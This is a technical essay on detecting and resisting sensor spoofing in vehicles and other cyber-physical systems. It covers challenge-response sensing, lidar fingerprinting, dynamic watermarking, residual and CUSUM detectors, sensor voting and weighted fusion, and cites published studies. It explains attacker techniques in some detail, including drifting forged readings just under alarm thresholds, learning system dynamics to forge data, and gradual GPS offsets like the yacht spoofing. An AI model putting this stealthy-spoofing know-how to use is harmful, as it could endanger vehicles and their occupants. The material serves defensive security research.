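Some wheel-speed sensors generate a magnetic field. A toothed steel ring turns with the wheel, and its passing teeth make the field at the sensor rise and fall. The frequency of this signal gives the wheel's speed. An attacker with a coil close to the sensor can add a second signal. In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) simulated such an attack on a car braking on ice. The attack made one rear wheel appear too slow, the anti-lock brakes reacted to the false speed, and the simulated car skidded off the road.

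Their defence, PyCRA, relies on the fact that the steel ring has no power source and can only respond to the sensor's field. The sensor normally emits a signal A(t). With PyCRA it emits

B(t) = u(t)A(t),

where u(t) is 1 most of the time but drops to 0 for a few milliseconds at random moments. In the simplest version, the received signal y(t) should then be zero, and the sensor declares an attack if it is not. An attacker who knows about PyCRA will try to stop transmitting as soon as the sensor falls silent, but cannot know the moment in advance and needs some time to react.

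The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade. In one example, it took 35 milliseconds to reach zero and the attacker's took only 2, so the sensor's fading signal would have hidden the attack. PyCRA therefore uses a mathematical model of the sensor to predict the fading signal ŷ(t), and subtracts it from the received one. The difference, z(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t), is the residual. The sensor averages its square over the last T samples,

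g(t) = (1/T) Σ z²(τ),

and raises an alarm if g(t) exceeds a threshold chosen from the normal noise level. In the example, this exposed the attacker within the 2 milliseconds.

### How quickly the attacker must react

Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on a ring from a Mazda RX-7, turned by an electric motor, with a second coil acting as the attacker. The ring produced a signal at 71 hertz, while the attacker's rose from 60 to just over 400. In more than 30 experiments, they varied how long the attacker took to stop. At 10,000 samples a second, the sensor could reliably detect attackers that took at least 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 samples a second, the minimum fell to between 100 and 200 microseconds. The researchers surveyed commercially available coils and concluded that any coil strong enough for the attack would take much longer than 200 microseconds to switch off.

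The sensor can sometimes recover the true speed as well. When it stops transmitting, the signal from the ring fades as the model predicts, while the attacker's signal lasts longer and has a different frequency. The sensor discards that frequency and uses the other. This usually worked when the attacker took 10 to 15 milliseconds to stop. PyCRA would therefore detect an attacker who stopped in one millisecond, but might not identify which of the two speeds was false.

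Shoukry and colleagues also used PyCRA to detect eavesdroppers on a reader for radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, such as those in door passes. An eavesdropper's antenna draws a little energy from the reader's field, which changes how the field responds when the reader switches it on and off. In over an hour of recordings, PyCRA detected every eavesdropper who was close enough to pick up the communication.

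The same researchers propose a "confusion phase" to slow the attacker down. After a silence, the sensor resumes at 1/β of its normal strength before returning to full strength. The attacker must detect this weak signal in noise to know when to resume. Resuming too early exposes the attack, and resuming too late gives the sensor some clean readings. If the attacker resumes too early in 1 per cent of silences, the sensor has at least a 63 per cent chance of catching the attack within 100 silences. Shoukry and colleagues prove that weakening the signal by a factor of β lengthens the attacker's delay by a factor of β², so a signal at one third of its normal strength would take nine times as long to detect. The proof gives only this ratio, not the length of the delay, so an attacker who receives the signal very clearly may still react quickly.

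### The sampling race

PyCRA's guarantee depends on the sensor sampling faster than the attacker can react. Shoukry and colleagues are right that no hardware can react instantly, but an attacker only needs to react between samples. At 10,000 samples a second, the sensor measures the signal once every 100 microseconds, so an attacker who notices the silence and stops transmitting before the next sample goes undetected.

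Shin and colleagues raised this objection in *Sampling Race* (2016) and demonstrated it in practice. They built PyCRA's check into a drop counter, a medical sensor that monitors an infusion by shining infrared light across the falling drops, and bypassed it with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. Light sources can switch far faster than a coil producing a strong magnetic field, so the results from the wheel sensor do not apply to optical sensors. If the defender samples faster, the attacker can buy faster electronics. PyCRA is most convincing where physics makes the attacker's transmitter slow, as with magnetic sensors.

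### Lidar pulses that are hard to predict

Lidar is harder to protect by silence alone. An attacker can fire a false pulse each time a genuine one arrives, and will then automatically stay quiet whenever the lidar does. However, waiting for the genuine pulse limits where the phantom can appear. If the attacker is d metres away and needs a time τ to respond, the false echo appears at a distance of

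d + cτ/2,

where c is the speed of light. An attacker 20 metres away who responds in 50 nanoseconds can place a phantom no closer than 27.5 metres. A phantom at 15 metres would require firing before the genuine pulse arrived, and the attacker can do that only by predicting when the lidar will fire. Random pulse timing therefore protects the space nearest the vehicle, where a phantom would cause the hardest braking.

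Some newer lidars also use pulse fingerprinting. They send a short group of pulses with a particular spacing, rather than a single pulse, and accept only echoes with the same spacing. If a lidar sent pairs of pulses and picked one of 16 spacings at random each time, an attacker who always used the same spacing would get about one in 16 false points accepted. Groups of four pulses would have three spacings, and so 4,096 combinations, but longer groups take more time, and each pulse must be weaker if the total energy has to stay within eye-safety limits.

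Fingerprinting does not stop an attacker from recording a group of pulses and sending it back unchanged, although the distance limit above still applies. It is also a poor defence against attacks that remove objects. A bright enough stream of false pulses could hide the genuine echo or distort its spacing, and the lidar would then reject a real pedestrian's echo along with the false ones.

### A secret variation in the controls

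A satellite receiver emits no signal to use as a challenge, but its readings should follow the vehicle's movements, so the vehicle can test it by moving slightly at random. In 2017 Bharadwaj Satchidanandan and P. R. Kumar published a method of this kind called dynamic watermarking. The watermark is a small random signal added to the control commands and kept secret from whoever supplies the readings.

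Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars*, explain the method with a system that has a single measured quantity:

y[t+1] = a y[t] + b u[t] + w[t+1].

Here y is the true value, such as the vehicle's deviation from its intended speed, and u is the control command. The known numbers a and b describe how the system responds, and w is random disturbance with variance σ_w². The controller works out an ordinary command g[t] from the readings, then adds the watermark e[t], which has variance σ_e², so that u[t] = g[t] + e[t]. The sensor reports z[t], which may differ from y[t]. For each step, the tester calculates how much of the reading the ordinary command leaves unexplained:

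r[t+1] = z[t+1] − a z[t] − b g[t].

If the readings are honest, r consists of the watermark's effect and the disturbance. Over a long period, two averages must therefore hold:

- Test 1: the average of (r[t+1] − b e[t])² equals σ_w².
- Test 2: the average of r[t+1]² equals b²σ_e² + σ_w².

An attacker who knows a, b and the ordinary commands can simulate the whole system and report the simulated values, but has to leave out the watermark e. In Test 1, the tester then subtracts a watermark that was never in the readings. If b = 1, the disturbance variance is 1 and the watermark variance is 0.25, the average is 1.25 instead of 1.

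The attacker could pass Test 1 by simulating a smaller disturbance, with variance 0.75, because 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. But Test 2 would then give 0.75 where it should give 1.25. To pass both tests, the readings have to satisfy

1.25 − 2 × average(r[t+1] e[t]) + 0.25 = 1,

so the average product of r and e must be 0.25. An attacker who knows nothing about e can only achieve an average of zero.

### How long the test takes and what it costs

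Random disturbance makes these averages fluctuate. With n independent samples of variance 1, the standard error of the measured variance is about √(2/n). For the expected value under attack, 1.25, to lie three standard errors above the normal value of 1, the test needs

n = 2 × (3/0.25)² = 288 samples.

At 20 samples a second, this takes about 14 seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 120 metres. Even then, an alarm threshold of 1.25 would miss the attack about half the time in any single period. The test would need about 1,460 samples to place the threshold three standard errors from the statistic's expected value both with and without an attack.

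Testing the product of the watermark and the remaining error is much faster. The average of (r[t+1] − e[t]) e[t] is zero if the readings are genuine and −0.25 in the simulated attack. With the same rates of false alarms and misses, this test takes about 180 samples, or 9 seconds. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) uses a product of this kind in one of its tests.

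The watermark makes control less precise. Suppose the controller sets g[t] = −a y[t], which cancels the effect of the previous value. Without a watermark, only the disturbance remains, and the output has a variance of 1. With the watermark, the variance rises to 1.25, and the typical deviation grows by about 12 per cent. Halving the watermark's variance would halve the added variance, but Test 1 would then need four times as many samples and the product test nearly twice as many.

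### Delays and wind

Real vehicles take more than one step to respond. If the watermark changes a vehicle's acceleration, it affects the speed first and the position a step later. Hespanhol and colleagues give an example in which an earlier test compares each position with the watermark from one step before. Since that watermark has not yet affected the position, the test passes even when an attacker has replaced every reading. The tester has to find how many steps the watermark takes to appear in the readings and compare each reading with the watermark from that many steps earlier.

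Steady wind can cause the opposite error, a false alarm, because it pushes the vehicle in a way that the model does not predict. Hespanhol and colleagues add the wind to the model as another unknown to estimate. In their simulations of an autonomous vehicle, the corrected test could distinguish wind from a false sensor, but a test without wind in its model could not. A heavy load or worn tyres would cause the same problem. A tester can avoid false alarms by allowing for larger errors, but then needs a stronger watermark or more time to detect an attack.

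### Tests on robots and vehicles

The clearest experimental support for watermarking comes from tests on a Segway robot. In *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018), Porter, Joshi and colleagues had the robot follow a straight line down a 16-metre hallway at 0.6 metres a second while it used lidar and wheel measurements to find its position. They compared watermarking with three passive tests, which look for unusual differences between readings and predictions without adding a signal.

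The first attack added random noise to the readings. The passive tests raised an alarm in 32 to 99 per cent of time steps, depending on their settings, and watermarking raised one in every step. The second attack replaced the readings with those of a simulated robot whose errors looked statistically normal. The passive tests then raised an alarm in at most 3 per cent of time steps, which was no higher than the false-alarm rate they were designed to have. Watermarking raised an alarm in 95 to 100 per cent of steps, using windows of only 20 to 30 steps.

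The watermark nearly doubled the robot's average position error, from 2.6 to 5.1 centimetres. Porter and colleagues considered this unimportant for following the line. A few extra centimetres would probably also be acceptable for a delivery vehicle in a three-metre lane. But the robot moved at walking pace, so the experiment provides little evidence about how random steering would affect passengers or tyres at higher speeds.

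In a second study, *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, Porter, Dey and colleagues (2020) extended the method to vehicles that turn and change speed. They drove a one-tenth-scale rover around a 38.8-metre track at up to 1.8 metres a second. Fifteen seconds into each of 20 runs, they replaced its readings with a recording from an earlier lap, blending the two over 0.15 seconds to hide the change. The test value rose above the alarm threshold and stayed there as the attack continued. They found the same in 200 simulated attacks on a full-size car travelling at up to 7 metres a second.

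These conditions were favourable because the position readings were precise. A motion-capture system measured the rover's position, and the simulated car's readings had random errors of about a tenth of a millimetre. An ordinary satellite receiver has errors of metres, which can easily hide the effect of a small watermark. The researchers set the threshold to give a false alarm in 0.2 per cent of time steps. At 20 steps a second, a false alarm would occur every 25 seconds on average, so a vehicle could not brake hard at every alarm.

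Ko and colleagues tested watermarks on two full-size sedans as a way to work out which network address belonged to which car. Each car added a secret variation to its controls and sent a record of it to a roadside unit, which measured the cars' movements by radar and matched them to the records. This shows that a watermark in a real car's controls can be measured from outside the car. The experiment assumed that all the cars were honest, so it did not test attack detection.

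### Systems with a finite set of states

The tests so far assume that a few linear equations describe the system. Reinforcement learning often uses a Markov decision process instead, in which the probability of each next state depends on the present state and the chosen action. *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Dey and Chatterjee, 2023) cites an extension of dynamic watermarking to processes with finitely many states and actions. The extension includes bounds on the average time between false alarms and the average delay in detecting an attack.

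A watermark can work without a continuous signal. Suppose a warehouse robot normally chooses "slow down" near a corner, but secretly chooses "keep speed" one time in ten. If slowing down leads to the next floor square 30 per cent of the time and keeping speed does so 80 per cent of the time, genuine position reports will show this difference. Forged reports that don't depend on the robot's secret choices will show it reaching that square about 35 per cent of the time after either action. Because the robot sometimes takes an action it would not otherwise choose, the designer can randomise only between actions that are safe in that state.

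If a learned policy picks its actions at random, those choices could already serve as a watermark, provided that the attacker cannot see them. Das and colleagues' results concern the reverse problem, in which the sensors can be trusted but an attacker controls some of the motors or other actuators. They note that an attack could stay hidden forever if the attacker controls all the actuators and knows the system and its commands.

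### Attackers who see the commands and learn the dynamics

Keeping the watermark secret matters more than keeping the system's equations secret. In the example above, the attacker knew a and b and was still caught. But an attacker who also reads the final command u[t] can include the watermark in the simulation, and the forged readings then pass both tests.

Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied an attacker who can read the commands but does not know a. The attacker first watches the genuine readings and commands for L steps and calculates an estimate â, then replaces the readings with a simulation based on it. The variance of the unexplained error approaches

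σ_w² + (â − a)²P,

where P is the average square of the forged readings. If the controller accepts a deviation of up to δ from σ_w², it will miss the attack whenever |â − a| is below √(δ/P). Khojasteh and colleagues prove that, over a long test, an attacker who uses ordinary least squares remains undetected with a probability of at least

1 − 2/(1 + δ/P)^(L/2).

With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.91, values from one of their examples, this is about 30 per cent after 20 steps of watching, 85 per cent after 50 and 99 per cent after 100. At 20 steps a second, the attacker would reach 99 per cent in five seconds. A real vehicle has more than one unknown number and would take longer to learn, but an attacker may be able to watch it for days.

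The controller can add noise to hamper the attacker's learning. In simulations with a disturbance variance of 1, Khojasteh and colleagues added noise with variances of 9 and 16, which lowered the attacker's success for the same learning time. With their controller, however, noise with a variance of 9 would raise the output variance from 1 to 10. They also warn that strong noise can help some learning methods because it makes the system's response easier to see.

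Secure Onboard Communication tags do not hide the contents of frames on the delivery vehicle's CAN bus. If the main computer sent the watermarked steering command in an ordinary frame, an intruder in any unit on that bus could read it. To keep the watermark secret, the vehicle would have to encrypt the command, or the steering unit would have to generate the watermark and run the test itself.

An attacker outside the vehicle may not need to read the commands. Position has a = 1, because a vehicle that does nothing stays where it is. If someone tracks the vehicle's true movements and forges satellite signals that show it two metres to the left, each reading is z[t] = y[t] + 2. The two metres cancel when the tester subtracts one reading from the next, and the readings still contain the full watermark. Both tests pass except for a brief disturbance when the attack begins, which the attacker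 can avoid by increasing the offset slowly. Watermarking should catch a replayed journey or a signal relayed from a fixed antenna, since neither follows the vehicle's secret movements.

### Sensors that neither method can test

PyCRA works only with a sensor that emits energy and a target that merely responds to that energy. Watermarking works only with a reading that the vehicle's own actions change in a known way. It can therefore test a camera's estimate of the vehicle's movement but not its reading of a speed limit, because the number on the sign stays the same however the vehicle steers. Neither method can test the colour of a traffic light, the outside temperature or another driver's report of braking.

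Both methods also fail to detect a staged scene. A sheet of cardboard in the street reflects a lidar's pulses with the right timing and fingerprint, and it appears to move correctly as the vehicle steers. Shoukry and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the measured object. In a slow system, a watermark can sometimes reveal the staging. If the customer's equipment secretly varied the cooling in the delivery vehicle, a thermometer beside an ice pack would respond less than the model predicted. The test would take many minutes, and it would fail if the driver could see the cooling commands and warm or cool the thermometer to match.

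## Comparing sensors with one another and with a model of motion

Random silences and secret steering variations work on only some sensors. A vehicle can test many more by comparing each reading with those of other sensors and with how vehicles move. These comparisons need no extra signal, but an attacker can evade them by making small changes or controlling enough of the sensors.

### The residual test

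Suppose the delivery vehicle is 100 metres along a straight street and travelling at 8 metres a second. A tenth of a second later it should be at 100.8 metres, but its satellite receiver reports 103.0. The residual r is therefore 2.2 metres.

Whether 2.2 metres is suspicious depends on the normal noise. If the error of the prediction has a variance of 0.1 square metres and the receiver's noise has a variance of 0.9, the residual has a variance of 1 and a standard deviation s of 1 metre. The test computes

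z = (r/s)² = 4.84

and raises an alarm if z exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 9, or three standard deviations, this reading passes. A Kalman filter then moves its estimate towards the reading by a fraction L of the residual. Here L = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, so the estimate moves by 22 centimetres.

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) combines the residuals from several sensors into one statistic, z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the vector of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix. If the noise is Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution, so the designer can calculate the threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate.

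### How far an attacker can go without an alarm

An attacker who knows the threshold can forge positions that lie just inside it. With a threshold of three standard deviations, each forged position is almost 3 metres ahead of the prediction and moves the estimate forward by 0.3 metres. The next prediction starts from the shifted estimate, so the attacker can repeat this. At ten readings a second, the estimate drifts from the true position by 3 metres a second. The table shows how the drift and the false alarms change with the threshold.

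| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Fastest drift without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.3 seconds | 1 m/s |
| 3 standard deviations | 37 seconds | 3 m/s |
| 4 standard deviations | 26 minutes | 4 m/s |
| 5 standard deviations | 2 days | 5 m/s |

Lowering the threshold from five standard deviations to three slows the attacker's drift by less than half but makes false alarms almost 5,000 times as frequent.

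Whether the error keeps growing depends on the system. If a deviation shrinks or grows by a factor a at each step, an attack that holds the residual at k standard deviations changes the error e according to

e[t+1] = a e[t] + Lks.

Position has a = 1, so the error grows by the same amount at every step. With a = 0.9, as for a temperature that gradually returns to normal, the error levels off at ten times the contribution of a single reading. With a above 1, it grows faster and faster. This is a worst case, because Murguia and Ruths assume that the attacker controls all the sensors and knows the model, the filter and the genuine readings. If the attacker did not control the wheel-speed sensor and the same test used its readings, a false drift of 3 metres a second along the street would soon be obvious.

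A test that accumulates evidence leaves less room. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total

S[t] = max(0, S[t−1] + z[t] − b)

and raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. For one sensor, z averages 1 in normal operation, so b has to be larger than 1 or the total will keep rising by itself. With b = 1.5, an attacker who holds z at 9 adds 7.5 per reading and passes a threshold of 20 on the third. To stay hidden for long, the attacker must keep the average of z at or below 1.5, which limits a steady residual to about 1.2 metres and the drift to 1.2 metres a second. That is much slower, but still enough to cross a three-metre lane in two and a half seconds.

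Another clue is that noise normally falls on both sides of the prediction, while these forged positions always lie on the same side. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check for this kind of pattern. The best attack against the combined test pushes the residual to the threshold as often as possible and keeps the remaining residuals small and opposite in sign. If half of all residuals have to be opposite, the drift falls by about half. A complete absence of false alarms might also look odd, so the "hidden" attacks described in *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) trigger alarms at the normal rate.

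### A yacht and a drifting estimate

A team led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin carried out a slow attack of this kind on a real ship. UT Austin's *spoofing a superyacht at sea* (2013) describes how the team sent false GPS signals to an $80 million yacht. Bhatti and Humphreys report in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that they took control of the 65-metre vessel in the Mediterranean.

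A ship can predict its position from its compass and its speed through the water, but wind and currents also move it. Navigators estimate this effect by comparing the prediction with the satellite position. A slowly growing false offset in the satellite position therefore looks like a slowly changing current. The autopilot then steers against this nonexistent current and takes the ship off course, although its display shows no deviation.

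Bhatti and Humphreys conclude that even the best combination of compass, speed measurements and a model of the ship could not reliably detect a subtle attack before the position error became dangerous. Comparing radar echoes with charted coastlines and buoys would help considerably, but the echoes and charts often match poorly even in normal conditions, and many crews don't trust the comparison. They also argue that the probability of the ship leaving its safe corridor without an alarm is a more useful measure of a detector than how quickly it raises one, since an undetected error of a few metres in open water does no harm.

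A prediction becomes useless as a check if it goes too long without correction. In 1995 the antenna cable of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* came loose, and its GPS unit began estimating the ship's position from compass and speed readings. The crew did not notice, and by the time the ship ran aground near Nantucket, the estimate was off by 31 kilometres.

Fusion with uncompromised sensors does not always correct the drift either. *Drift with Devil* (2020) examined the software that combines satellite, lidar and motion data to position cars running Baidu's Apollo. During some periods, forged GPS signals alone came to dominate the estimate, and the deviation grew exponentially, by a factor of at least 1.3 per step in the cases with very large deviations. At that rate, an error of 10 centimetres reaches 3 metres in 13 steps. A residual test can make this worse, because once the estimate has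 moved far enough, the uncompromised lidar position lies far from the prediction and the test rejects it.

### Voting among sensors

Comparing sensors directly avoids relying on a prediction that the attacker may already have shifted. Suppose three sensors measure the distance to the van ahead and report 10.0, 10.1 and 14.0 metres, and the last reading is false. The mean is 11.4, which matches none of the readings, while the median is 10.1. If the false reading were 140 metres, the mean would rise to 53.4 and the median would stay at 10.1. But if two sensors gave false readings of 14.0 and 14.1, the median would be 14.0, one of the false readings.

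In general, q corrupted sensors out of p that measure the same quantity can be outvoted only if

p > 2q.

If at most q of p sensors are dishonest and p > 2q, the honest sensors are a majority, and the median always lies within the range of their readings. With p = 2q, two sensors might report 10 metres and two 14, and there would be no way to calculate which pair was honest. A single honest sensor is enough to reveal a large disagreement, though not to resolve it. The requirement that p > 2q changes if particular sensors are known beforehand to be honest.

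### When sensors measure different things

Counting sensors is not enough when they measure different quantities. Consider these readings from a vehicle that is moving along a straight street at constant speed:

| Sensor | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | 0 m | 10 m | 20 m |
| Lidar position on a stored map | 50 m | 60 m | 70 m |
| Wheel speed | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |

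Only one of the three sensors gives a false reading, so p > 2q holds. But the wheel speed is consistent with both the satellite position and the lidar position, so the vehicle cannot determine which of the two is wrong.

The missing condition concerns whether the system is observable from a set of sensors, meaning that their readings over time determine its state, here its position and speed. Position readings determine both, because speed follows from the differences between them, but speed readings do not determine position, because two vehicles 50 metres apart can have the same speed throughout. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove a result equivalent to the rule that the state can be recovered despite any q corrupted sensors exactly when the system remains observable after any 2q sensors are removed.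 In the example, removing the two position sensors leaves only wheel speed, so the condition fails for q = 1. It would hold if a third position sensor replaced the wheel-speed sensor.

The proof supposes that removing some set of 2q sensors makes the system unobservable. Then there are two possible histories, A and B, in which the remaining sensors would give the same readings. Suppose q of the removed sensors report what they would measure in A, and the other q report what they would measure in B. The same data then fit either A with the second group corrupted or B with the first group corrupted. Both explanations require only q corrupted sensors, so no algorithm can tell which history is true.

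The argument also works in reverse. Suppose two different states are consistent with the same readings, each with its own set of at most q corrupted sensors. Every sensor outside those two sets must then give the same readings for both states. Removing both sets, at most 2q sensors in total, therefore leaves a system that is not observable.

Taking readings over more time steps can help a system tolerate more corrupted sensors, but Fawzi and colleagues show that this number stops rising after n steps, where n is the number of state variables. They also prove that "almost all" linear systems reach the maximum, which is tolerating the corruption of any number of sensors below half the total, but the exceptions include systems in which some sensors do not respond to some variables. A wheel-speed sensor, for example, does not respond to position.

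Their result assumes an exact linear model, no noise and a fixed set of corrupted sensors. The last assumption is reasonable if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state, but less so if an attacker can switch a laser from the camera to the lidar within a second.

### Searching for the honest sensors

Even if the uncorrupted sensors determine the state, the vehicle still has to identify them. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives a direct method, which tests subsets of p − q sensors one at a time until it finds one whose readings agree with the model to within the noise. With 10 sensors, 4 of them corrupted, there are at most 210 subsets to test. With 50 sensors, 20 of them corrupted, there are about 47 trillion, and a computer that tested a million a second could take 18 months.

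Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, show that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even checking whether a system meets the 2q condition is hard in general. But many practical cases are easier. A linear system's motion combines basic patterns, each growing, fading or oscillating at its own rate. If, for every pattern, at least 2q + 1 sensors can each observe it fully, a computer can find the state in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) instead uses a logic solver to search the possible sets of corrupted sensors.

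Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster approximation to the exact search for the state that disagrees with the fewest sensors. Their method finds the state with the smallest total disagreement, adding up the size of each sensor's error over time. For sensors that all measure the same quantity once, this gives the median. The approximation can fail where the exact search succeeds, because larger errors add more to the total. For example, if one of three sensors has an output that changes ten times as much as the others' for the same change in state, it can outweigh both of them when it is false. The designer can reduce this problem by rescaling the outputs.

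### Removing false data before a learned estimator

These methods need equations for the system. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, developed a filter for learned estimators, which may have no such equations. It needs no formula for the noise and no limit on the number of corrupted sensors, and the set of corrupted sensors may change at every step. It does need training data that are free of attacks and cover all normal behaviour. The filter works in stages:

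1. An anomaly detector, trained on the clean data, rejects sequences that do not look like any normal journey. An attacker can pass this stage by substituting a different normal journey.
2. A random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, uses previously accepted readings to predict what an honest sensor should report next. The filter rejects a reading if its difference from the prediction falls outside an interval that contained, for example, 99.9 per cent of the differences in the clean data.
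3. An optional stage sorts the remaining differences into 25 narrow ranges. If one range contains more sensors than the clean data would make likely, the filter removes the excess. This targets attackers who place many false readings just inside the edge of the interval.

Fang and colleagues tested the filter on journeys simulated in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with random noise added. When 40 of 50 sensors reported randomly chosen false journeys, the first two stages gave the same error, to two decimal places, as an ideal estimator given the identities of the false sensors.

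Forty out of 50 is far above the majority limit. The filter can exceed that limit because it uses a prediction based on earlier readings instead of a vote among the sensors, and the false journeys were usually far from that prediction. The filter could reject the honest sensors if the prediction were wrong, or if the vehicle made a genuine but unusual movement, such as a sudden swerve that was missing from the training data.

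An informed attacker did more damage. With 40 false readings at the edge of the interval, the error without the third stage was 3.8 times that of the ideal estimator, and adding the third stage removed almost all of the difference. Against the worst attack on all three stages, a stricter setting kept the error within twice that of the ideal estimator. However, this setting also made the error about 1.8 times the ideal when nobody was attacking, so the vehicle's estimates would be less accurate all the time. In a test of 70,000 steps with a still stricter setting, the error was about 1.5 times its value after 150 steps, so false data did not build up quickly in the predictions.

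These results come from simulated data with one quantity to estimate and independent noise at each sensor. The researchers found no suitable measured data with enough sensors. The smallest group they report had 10 sensors, 5 of them false, whereas a delivery vehicle may have only three or four independent measurements of its position. The final estimator was also given the noise distribution, though the filter was not, so the reported errors don't show how well a learned estimator would do in its place.

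### Two cameras are not always two votes

A majority vote protects against an attacker who has to corrupt each sensor separately. If three cameras each have a 1 per cent chance of misreading a sign, and their errors are independent, at least two misread it about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if one sticker misleads all three whenever it misleads any of them, the majority is wrong 1 per cent of the time, as often as a single camera.

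If a vehicle takes a majority vote among two cameras and a lidar to decide whether there is a pedestrian ahead, a picture printed on a board can deceive both cameras and outvote the lidar. It helps to count the separate things an attacker would have to do rather than the devices. The two cameras would then share one vote, and the vehicle would need a further source, such as radar, to settle a disagreement between camera and lidar. Even those votes are not fully independent, because an object can be designed to deceive several kinds of sensor at once.

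Some dependencies between sensors are less obvious. Ships carry a second satellite receiver as a backup, but Bhatti and Humphreys point out that false signals affect both receivers equally. A satellite compass calculates the ship's heading from the same kind of signals. Other ships broadcast their positions by radio, but they get those positions from satellites too. If the delivery vehicle's lidar software uses the satellite position to decide which part of its map to search, a false position can lead to a false lidar match.

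A designer cannot find all of these dependencies by measuring how the sensors' errors vary together in normal driving. The covariances in Σ describe ordinary noise, and two cameras whose ordinary noise is almost independent may still make the same mistake when they see the same sticker. The designer also has to trace which signals, software, maps and power supplies the sensors share, and test the sensors together against a false scene.

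## Calculating how much weight each source gets

Once the delivery vehicle has compared its sensors' readings, it still needs a single position to steer by. Each source's weight determines how far its reading moves that position. Some neural networks learn such weights from data, but a small example worked by hand shows which false readings a weighting rule can guard against.

### Weighting by precision

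Suppose that source A is authenticated and puts the vehicle at 0 metres along a street, with a standard deviation σ_A of 1 metre. Source B is unauthenticated and reports 6 metres, with a standard deviation σ_B of 0.5 metres. If w is B's weight and the errors are independent, the combined estimate and its variance are

x = (1 − w)a + wb and V = (1 − w)²σ_A² + w²σ_B².

Setting the derivative of V to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

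w = σ_A²/(σ_A² + σ_B²).

Each source's share is therefore proportional to 1/σ², which is why the method is called inverse-variance weighting. Here w = 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the estimate is 4.8 metres. A Kalman filter does the same calculation with its prediction in place of A.

No other weighted average is more precise if both sources are honest and state their errors correctly. But the formula gives more weight to a source that states a smaller error, and B can state any error it likes. If B stated an error of 0.1 metres, it would get a weight of 0.99 and move the estimate to 5.94 metres. The formula also ignores how far apart the readings are. With the original errors, the result has a standard deviation of 0.45 metres, the same as if A and B had agreed, although honest readings with those errors would differ by 6 metres or more less than once in ten million times.

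### Allowing for a dishonest source

The vehicle can do better by treating B's honesty as uncertain. Let p be the probability, before the readings arrive, that B is honest. If B is honest, the disagreement d = b − a has a variance of 1.25 and the density

f(d) = e^(−d²/2.5)/√(2.5π).

If B is dishonest, assume that its reading could lie anywhere on a 100-metre stretch with equal probability, a density of 0.01 per metre. Assume also, for now, that A is honest. Bayes' rule then gives

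P(honest | d) = p f(d)/[p f(d) + 0.01(1 − p)].

With p = 0.9, a disagreement of 6 metres cuts the probability that B is honest to about 0.0002. The vehicle would move its estimate 0.8d from A's reading if B were honest, and would use A's reading alone if not. Averaging these two cases by their probabilities moves the estimate by less than a millimetre.

A disagreement of 2 metres instead raises the probability that B is honest from 0.9 to 0.98, because an honest B would produce it about seven times as often as a random liar would. The estimate moves by 1.58 metres, almost as far as the 1.6 metres under plain inverse-variance weighting. The last column of the table assumes an attacker who knows A's reading and chooses the most damaging lie.

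| Prior probability that B is honest | Probability after a 2 m disagreement | Shift at 2 m | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.58 m | 2.17 m |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.40 m | 1.50 m |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.71 m | 0.75 m |

Cutting the prior from 0.9 to 0.5 hardly protects the vehicle against the 2-metre lie. Keeping the resulting shift below half a metre would require a prior below about 0.06, and the vehicle would then benefit little from B's honest reports.

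A more realistic model of the attacker does not help much either. Real attackers choose plausible readings, so the vehicle could assume that dishonest readings look like honest ones. A disagreement would then be no evidence about B's honesty, the probability would stay at 0.9, and the estimate would still move by 1.44 metres. A low prior protects against readings that are far off, but only a cap on B's influence or an independent check limits an attacker who sends plausible ones. Repeated readings can provide such a check. Over ten pairs with independent errors, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to 0.35 metres, so a constant 2-metre offset stands out. But satellite positioning errors can persist for minutes, so ten readings taken within a second do not have independent errors.

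The assumption that A is honest matters a great deal. Suppose A is honest with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.9, and that they disagree by 6 metres. The odds that B is the false one are then (0.99 × 0.1)/(0.01 × 0.9), or 11 to 1. These odds come entirely from the priors because, by the 2q condition, the two readings cannot show which source is wrong. If A were a satellite receiver picking up a relayed signal with valid authentication tags, the vehicle would blame B even though A was wrong.

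### Gates, discounts and caps

Designers often use simpler rules than the full probability calculation. The next table applies them to the same two sources.

| Rule | Shift at 2 m | Shift at 6 m | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | 1.60 m | 4.80 m | no limit |
| Honest-or-not calculation, prior 0.9 | 1.58 m | under 1 mm | 2.17 m |
| Gate at three standard deviations | 1.60 m | 0 | 2.68 m |
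| B's stated precision multiplied by 0.5 | 1.33 m | 4.00 m | no limit |
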